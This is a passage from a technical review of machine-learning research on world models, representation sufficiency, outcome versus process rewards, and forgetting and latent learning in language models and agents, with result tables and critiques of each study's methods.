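CausalDreamer did better with new backgrounds and a new object, but worse in all three new mazes. In four new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than random actions. Each score is an average over only 20 episodes, and the researchers ran no significance tests. A model with the same amount of extra training but no separation scored 0.167 on the training tasks, but the researchers don't report its scores on the changed tasks.

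The separation may also not explain the improved planning. The reward head that scores the planner's options reads all four groups, so a changed background can still affect it. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting the head in future work. They also didn't test whether information that matters for the reward stays out of the other two groups.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng et al., ICML 2026) uses a mask instead of fixed groups. DreamerV3 learns a broad state s, partly by reconstruction. For each task, a mask m weights each component of s between 0 and 1, and the policy receives only the masked state. One training term favours masks that keep information useful for predicting the task's reward. Another rewards information about the task description and penalises the mask's total size.

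In the three-bit world, s could hold all three bits while the mask for the first task passes only A. If the reward then moved to B, the agent could learn a new mask without having to learn to encode B. But Feng and colleagues also fine-tune the encoder and add components to s for each new task, so their tests don't isolate this advantage.

The agent explores each environment before learning its mask, choosing behaviour that reveals hidden factors, such as lifting two cubes to learn which is heavier. In a block-stacking task, probes showed that the masked state closely matched the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper. The probes did not find object size or whether the gripper was open, although the data contained signals about the gripper. A representation designed to be sufficient can still lack a detail needed for grasping.

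On Meta-World, the agent trained on tasks such as unlocking a door and opening a drawer, then did better than the comparison agents at learning new ones such as opening a door and pushing a coffee cup. Removing the mask reduced performance on the new tasks more than removing any other term of the world-model loss, which supports the view that irrelevant information interferes with transfer. But the agents received information about each new task and trained on it, so the result supports choosing a small part of a broad state once the task is known, but not deleting the rest beforehand. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies a similar idea to latent prediction. It gives a JEPA world model an additional encoder, trained on bisimulation distances, so that planning can ignore irrelevant visual features.

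### Nuisance for now or nuisance for good

The benefit of discarding a variable depends on whether it is irrelevant to every later task or only to the present one. The distractor experiments use backgrounds that the robot will never have to act on, so an encoder that drops them loses nothing. The training reward isn't enough to identify such variables, because neither B nor N affects a reward for A. Deciding which variables to keep requires other evidence, such as a list of likely tasks, training on several rewards, or knowledge of what tends to persist or respond to the agent.

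Even then, the choice depends on how much reward is lost by keeping B and by dropping it. Suppose that keeping B lowers the average reward on every task by 0.02, because it takes up room or interferes with the heads. If the encoder stays frozen, dropping B lowers the reward by 0.5 on any task that needs it. Keeping B is then worthwhile if more than about 4% of later tasks will need it. If retraining can quickly recover most of that 0.5, keeping B is worthwhile only if a larger share of tasks will need it. A cluttered video background could raise the 0.02 considerably, while a mask that hides B from the present policy could bring it close to zero.

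## Language models trained with outcome rewards

A language model learns a great deal before it receives any reward. It is first trained with a broad prediction loss, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Developers then adapt the model during post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, it generates its own answers and receives a reward when the final result is correct, regardless of how it got there.

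A pretrained language model is like an agent in the three-bit world that already encodes both A and B because it has learned to predict future frames. Rewarding A then causes harm only if it pushes B out or stops the model from using it, so the removal premise has to be that training does one of these. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that the model encodes B, since next-token prediction missed a useful variable in one of Vakalis's experiments, but it gives the model a much fuller representation to start from.

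A language model's representation of a task also depends on the prompt. Halvagal and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a text version of their labyrinth. Positions with the same best action had similar representations whether the prompt drew the labyrinth as a tree or listed its connections. The representations distinguished positions with the same role in the task from others at the same depth only when the prompt drew the tree. The researchers say it is unknown whether reward training changes such representations.

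### A theorem about shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome rewards lead language models to rely on shortcuts. They distinguish a causal feature C, the reasoning that gives the right answer however someone words the problem, from a shortcut feature S, a pattern that goes with the right answer only in the training data. The reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

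- on the training problems, R is independent of C given S;
- S is much easier to learn than C, as measured by how many examples a network with random starting weights needs to learn each one.

The theorem is that outcome training then admits a representation Z\* that is sufficient for the reward and depends only on S, so that

I(Z\*; C|S) = 0.

In an approximate version, this quantity is small instead of zero.

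For example, the bright square B and the faint mark A always agree in training, so a code that stores only B earns the full reward and is admissible. That code is also easier to learn, because B is easier to learn than A. The proof establishes both points, but then infers that training favours the code without analysing a training algorithm. It therefore doesn't show that training must end at the shortcut code, or that a network that has learned S won't go on to learn C as well. Chen and colleagues describe the information bottleneck as a conceptual stand-in for the real training loss, and they rely on gradient descent to supply the pressure towards compression. The general argument relies on the same disputed step.

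The formula is also weaker evidence of lost information than it appears. If A and B always agree, knowing B leaves no uncertainty about A, so I(Z;A|B) is zero for every code, including one that stores both. The quantity can distinguish between codes only on problems where A and B differ. The measure of difficulty also assumes random starting weights, but a pretrained model may already be able to do much of the reasoning, in which case C could be easy to learn as well.

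A second theorem gives a lower bound on the loss of a model that uses only the shortcut. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut still works, and let δ be the smallest average loss on the rest. The model's expected loss on new problems is then at least (1 − η)δ, regardless of the number of training examples. If the shortcut works on 80% of problem types and δ is 0.5, the loss is at least 0.1. This plausibly explains why more problems of the same kind might not help, whereas problems on which the shortcut fails could.

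Chen and colleagues propose process supervision as a remedy, in which a grader scores each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. They prove that if a shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps, a model that relies on it can't be optimal under process rewards. The result depends on that assumption, since a shortcut that also produced steps good enough to satisfy the grader would survive.

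### Arithmetic with altered rules

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite each one with an explicitly altered rule. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They removed the problems that became unsolvable, which left 472. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

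| Model | Supervision | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome | 68.01 | 38.14 | 29.87 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | process | 69.92 | 58.69 | 11.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | outcome | 79.24 | 43.64 | 35.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | process | 81.06 | 73.35 | 7.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | outcome | 46.44 | 22.03 | 24.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | process | 47.80 | 36.78 | 11.02 |

Process supervision added less than 2 points on ordinary problems but 15 to 30 points on altered ones. Two models with almost the same benchmark score can therefore respond very differently when a rule changes.

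The results don't show that outcome rewards caused the drop, because the table has no row for the models before this training. Pretraining data contains many calculations that multiply before adding, so the models may already have had the same gap. The paper also doesn't describe the training problems or name the reinforcement-learning algorithm. It reports only the software, the hardware and the use of default settings. If the process grader checked steps against altered rules during training, for example, only the models it graded would have been trained on the tested task.

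Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may become better at memorising shortcuts, because under outcome supervision the gap between scores with ordinary and altered rules was 29.87 points for the smaller Qwen model and 35.60 for the larger. But the larger model also did better on altered problems, and each model's score with altered rules was about 55% of its score with ordinary ones. The larger model's gap may therefore be wider simply because it scored higher with ordinary rules.

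They then looked for the altered rules inside the models. They made problems in which a symbol's usual meaning no longer indicated the operation (a plus sign might stand for multiplication) and trained linear probes on every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the outcome-trained models, probes identified the printed symbol almost perfectly from the first layer, but their accuracy on the intended operation stayed close to chance in every layer. In the process-trained models, accuracy on the operation rose in layers 16 to 24. All the probe results come from a single run per model.

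The symbol is in the input, so reading it from an early layer is not a sign of a shortcut. The failure to read the operation is more interesting, but it can't mean that the outcome-trained models had no access to altered rules, because Qwen2.5-7B still solved about 206 of the 472 altered problems under marking that required it to follow the new rule. Chen and colleagues also found that outcome-trained models often restated the new rule correctly, then went back to the usual order of operations a few steps later. The rule was already in the model's own text, so the error came from failing to apply it.

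The experiment differs from the brittleness argument in two other ways. First, the models went wrong by relying on knowledge from pretraining, so the shortcut came from broad prediction. Second, process supervision is a more detailed reward, not a prediction loss. Its success therefore supports rewarding more of what matters, as Vakalis did by adding independent reward targets, but doesn't support training a model to predict its observations.

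### Changed rules after reward training and after imitation

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) included the untrained comparison that Chen and colleagues lacked, and got a more favourable result for rewards. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes in text and images, an initial round of SFT. They then trained it further on one version of a task, with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, and tested it on another version.

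One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule they add up to 27, so the model has to find another solution, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. The other task was navigating city streets from written directions. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt included the rule that applied.

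The table shows performance under the new rule. The card figures are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation figures are the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before further training | After reward training | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
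| navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In every case, reward training on one rule improved performance on the other, while SFT made it worse. The gains in the card game were modest, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. In text navigation, SFT reduced performance from 80.8% to 1.3%, a drop so large that the model may have just kept giving compass directions, the only kind of answer it had seen during SFT.

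Chu and colleagues report the same contrast when the task's appearance changed, for example from black suits to red ones. They also found that outcome rewards made the model better at recognising the cards. This fits the theory of reward-sufficient codes, because a player that misreads a card can't make 24. They didn't test whether the model kept information that the card game never needed. SFT was still useful, because the initial round stabilised the format of the model's answers, which the later reward training depended on.

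The two methods also trained on different material. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several attempts and received text feedback from a checking program after each one. Later work suggests that such differences in data matter considerably. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the generalization gap in vision-language models by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites evidence that relatively small models trained with SFT on answers distilled from another model can reason as well as or better than reward-trained ones.

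### How much a model forgets

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how training affects abilities that the new task doesn't use, which is closer to the question about B. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either reinforcement learning or SFT. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct worked answers from stronger models. They tested each model on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Because training less reduces forgetting with any method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old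 abilities.

Scores on the old abilities hardly changed as the new skill improved with reward training, but they fell substantially with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss elsewhere. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same contrast when tested on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model's answers. Suppose a network is shown a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. Before training, it answers a picture of a 4 with "4" half the time, "2" a fifth of the time, and an odd digit otherwise. Reward training makes the correct answers more likely in proportion to how often the network already gives them, so the network tends towards 71% "4" and 29% "2". Of all the distributions with no wrong answers, this one is closest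 to the original, with a KL divergence of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats. SFT on examples that label every even digit "2" would move the network 1.61 nats.

The researchers built this task and first trained a small network on both digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)],

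the average divergence between the original model π₀ and the new model π on the new task's inputs. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how much the weights or activations had changed accounted for at most 58%.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this kind of reward training converges to the closest solution that always succeeds. It acknowledges that these conditions don't hold exactly for neural networks. The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction, from π to π₀, but that measure predicted forgetting nearly as well, at 93%.

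Further tests show that models forget less when they learn from answers they were already fairly likely to give, and that the reward itself isn't what protects old abilities. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct digit labels closest to the network's original predictions and used them for SFT, the network forgot even less than it did with reward training. SFT on answers written by a reward-trained model matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. In the chemistry task, training on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while adding another model's wrong answers to the SFT data didn't help.

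The researchers also compared the models' representations directly. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original model and to fine-tuned ones with similar accuracy on the new task, then compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means each paragraph has the same neighbours as in the original model, the reward-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. This begins to answer the question Halvagal and colleagues raised, at least for one small model. A score of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that any particular variable survived, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward training leaves only the information needed to obtain the reward.

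These results fit the earlier point that a model doesn't lose B just because the reward doesn't depend on it; something else has to remove it. They also suggest another explanation for the results on the altered arithmetic problems. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps its habits as well as its knowledge, so outcome training may have preserved the habit of multiplying before adding rather than created it.

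It is unclear how far the result extends. Shenfeld and colleagues used models of moderate size, and they say that behaviour at the largest scales remains unknown. They also trained the language models with rewards for only one pass through the data. Because they compared reward training with SFT, their result doesn't show whether adding a prediction loss to reward training would help it retain even more.

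### Knowledge that a model can recite but not use

Keeping information doesn't ensure that a model can use it for a new purpose. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), named after the rat experiments, argues that neural networks mostly lack this ability. In its simplest example, a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can later answer "Who did Plato teach?" It can also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in the prompt, but usually not otherwise, even though it has learned the fact and knows how to reverse such facts.

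One test used 4,096 codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. The model trained on the full definitions and on messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, the training messages never used certain symbols, so those pairs appeared only in the definitions. After training, the model could recite the definitions and encode new messages with familiar symbols. It could also encode the unused symbols if the definition was in the prompt. When it had to work from memory, its accuracy on messages made only of unused symbols was close to zero. It did equally badly on 200 reversed facts held out from a set of 20,000 relations, even though it had trained on the other 19,800 reversals.

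In a third test, an agent that could see only the 5 × 5 area around itself moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects. Fifteen of the objects served as goals during training. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. It was much worse at finding these five than at finding the familiar goals from new starting points, and some of its success came from simply exploring.

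These failures are a problem for the proposed remedy because the models already had sufficiency objectives. The maze agents that learned from rewards also had to reconstruct their visual and text inputs. Another version learned to predict the next token in sequences of observations and best actions, and the codebook model learned to predict its whole training text. The codebook result is the clearest evidence, since the model could recite the pairs it failed to apply. Reconstruction may have been too weak an objective in the maze, because an agent can reconstruct what it sees now without remembering where an object was ten steps ago.

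Lampinen and colleagues tested episodic memory as a remedy. They placed a few past training episodes, at least one of them relevant, in the model's context. The model then reached high accuracy on the unused codebook symbols and the held-out reversals. Its maze results improved significantly but remained far from perfect. Neither larger training batches nor irrelevant episodes produced the same benefit.

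Retrieval lets the model read the original input again. In the three-bit world, this would be like replaying an old frame after the reward has moved to B, so it wouldn't matter whether the code had kept B. Unlike adding a reward head for B or training on rewritten versions of each fact, retrieval doesn't require the designer to guess in advance which facts will matter.

However, the researchers chose the relevant episodes themselves, which avoids the hard problem of finding them among millions. The models also had to learn how to use these episodes. When the training data contained no sequences showing a fact with its reversal, retrieval raised accuracy on the held-out reversals to only about 12%. The equivalent figure for codebooks was about 6%.

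The language-like tests used models trained from scratch on artificial data, and large pretrained models sometimes do better. In a study cited by Lampinen and colleagues, a model learned from separate documents that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's model, it could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues say that success rates in such studies are usually low, and that word associations may be enough to suggest the answer. In their own tests, models generalised fairly well when such cues were available, for example when most of what a model had learned about eagles also applied to other birds with wings.

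### Predicting what a website does next

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, for example to click a button or call a program, and reads the result as text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, added a prediction loss to such agents in four steps:

1. They start with recorded expert demonstrations, each a list of states s and expert actions.
2. At each state, the agent proposes several other actions a. The researchers carry them out and record the next state s′.
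3. The agent trains to predict the recorded next states by minimising −Σ log p(s′|s,a), with the expert's own transitions included.
4. The same network then trains to imitate the expert's actions.

An agent that books flights might enter an invalid date and learn to predict the error message. This requires no reward, which is useful because websites rarely report whether a user has filled in a form correctly. In a second method, the agent writes explanations of why the expert's action was better than its own.

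They report that both methods beat imitation alone across eight environments and several model families, and improved performance outside the training domain. With half the expert data or less, agents trained with these methods matched agents trained only by imitation. In environments with rewards, agents trained with these methods also performed better after subsequent reinforcement learning than those that had only imitated.

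This is the most encouraging evidence for prediction losses in language-model agents, but it bears only indirectly on the brittleness argument. The main comparison is with agents that never saw the results of their own mistakes. The added loss came with new experience, up to ten times as many examples as the expert data, so a gain over imitation could come from the loss or from the extra experience. The prediction stage also ends before reward training begins, so it gives the agent a better starting point but doesn't protect information during reward training.

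A short error message on a long page contributes little to the total loss, so the model may also fail to represent it, just as models trained on pixel reconstruction can miss small objects.

### Predicting what a memory will need

An agent working on a long task often can't keep its whole history in its context, so it writes a summary and updates it after each step. This summary is part of the agent's representation, in the form of text. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether added training losses help an agent write better summaries.

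Their starting point is the theory of information states, in which a good summary predicts both the reward and the next summary. One loss, Reward Preservation, trains the network's internal code to predict a label for whether an action completed a subtask, was invalid or did neither. Another, Predictive Preservation, trains it to predict the meaning of the next observation and summary. If F(h) is the prediction from the internal code h, and φ(c′) is a fixed numerical encoding of the real next text, the loss is

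1 − cos(F(h), φ(c′)).

Two further losses match the code to a reference summary and make it less sensitive to changes in the previous one.

The researchers applied the losses only during an initial stage of imitation, then continued with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded experience. The table gives results on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science experiments scored by average progress, and ALFWorld, a set of household chores scored by success rate. The first four columns are for Llama-3.2-3B and the last is for Qwen3.5-2B, which had only the imitation stage.

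| Losses during imitation | ScienceWorld, imitation | ScienceWorld, after rewards | ALFWorld, imitation | ALFWorld, after rewards | ALFWorld, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation only | 45.23 | 42.11 | 92.54 | 92.54 | 94.03 |
| with Predictive Preservation | 44.46 | 46.31 | 91.79 | 92.54 | 94.78 |
| with Reward Preservation | 49.01 | 50.48 | 95.52 | 94.78 | 96.27 |
| with reference matching | 40.90 | 44.62 | 90.30 | 91.04 | 89.55 |
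| with reduced sensitivity | 48.63 | 49.02 | 94.78 | 94.03 | 94.03 |
| with all four | 47.73 | 49.65 | 91.79 | 93.28 | 93.28 |

Predictive Preservation, the loss closest to a world model, scored slightly below imitation alone on both sets of unseen tasks with Llama and slightly above it with Qwen. The ALFWorld differences are tiny, since there were only 134 unseen episodes and each one is worth 0.75 points. Predicting the reward label gave the best result in every column.

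The ScienceWorld scores after reward training look more promising for prediction, but the benefit isn't specific to it. The plain agent's score fell from 45.23 to 42.11, while the agent with Predictive Preservation improved to 46.31. Every other agent with an added loss also improved at this stage, including the one trained only to be less sensitive to its previous summary. All the results come from a single random seed.

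Choi and colleagues present the effect on memory as a hypothesis. They expect Predictive Preservation to help an agent retain facts that distinguish possible futures even when the reward labels are the same, but they haven't counted how many true facts the agent's summaries keep. Their only detailed analysis of summaries is of an agent trained by imitation alone, which kept recording an unknown substance in a metal pot after repeatedly observing that the pot was empty.

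The design may also have limited what the network learned from the prediction loss. During training, the network reads the complete reference summary before it makes its prediction, and much of the next summary is likely to repeat that text. The network could therefore predict well by copying facts already chosen for the reference summary, without learning to choose them itself.
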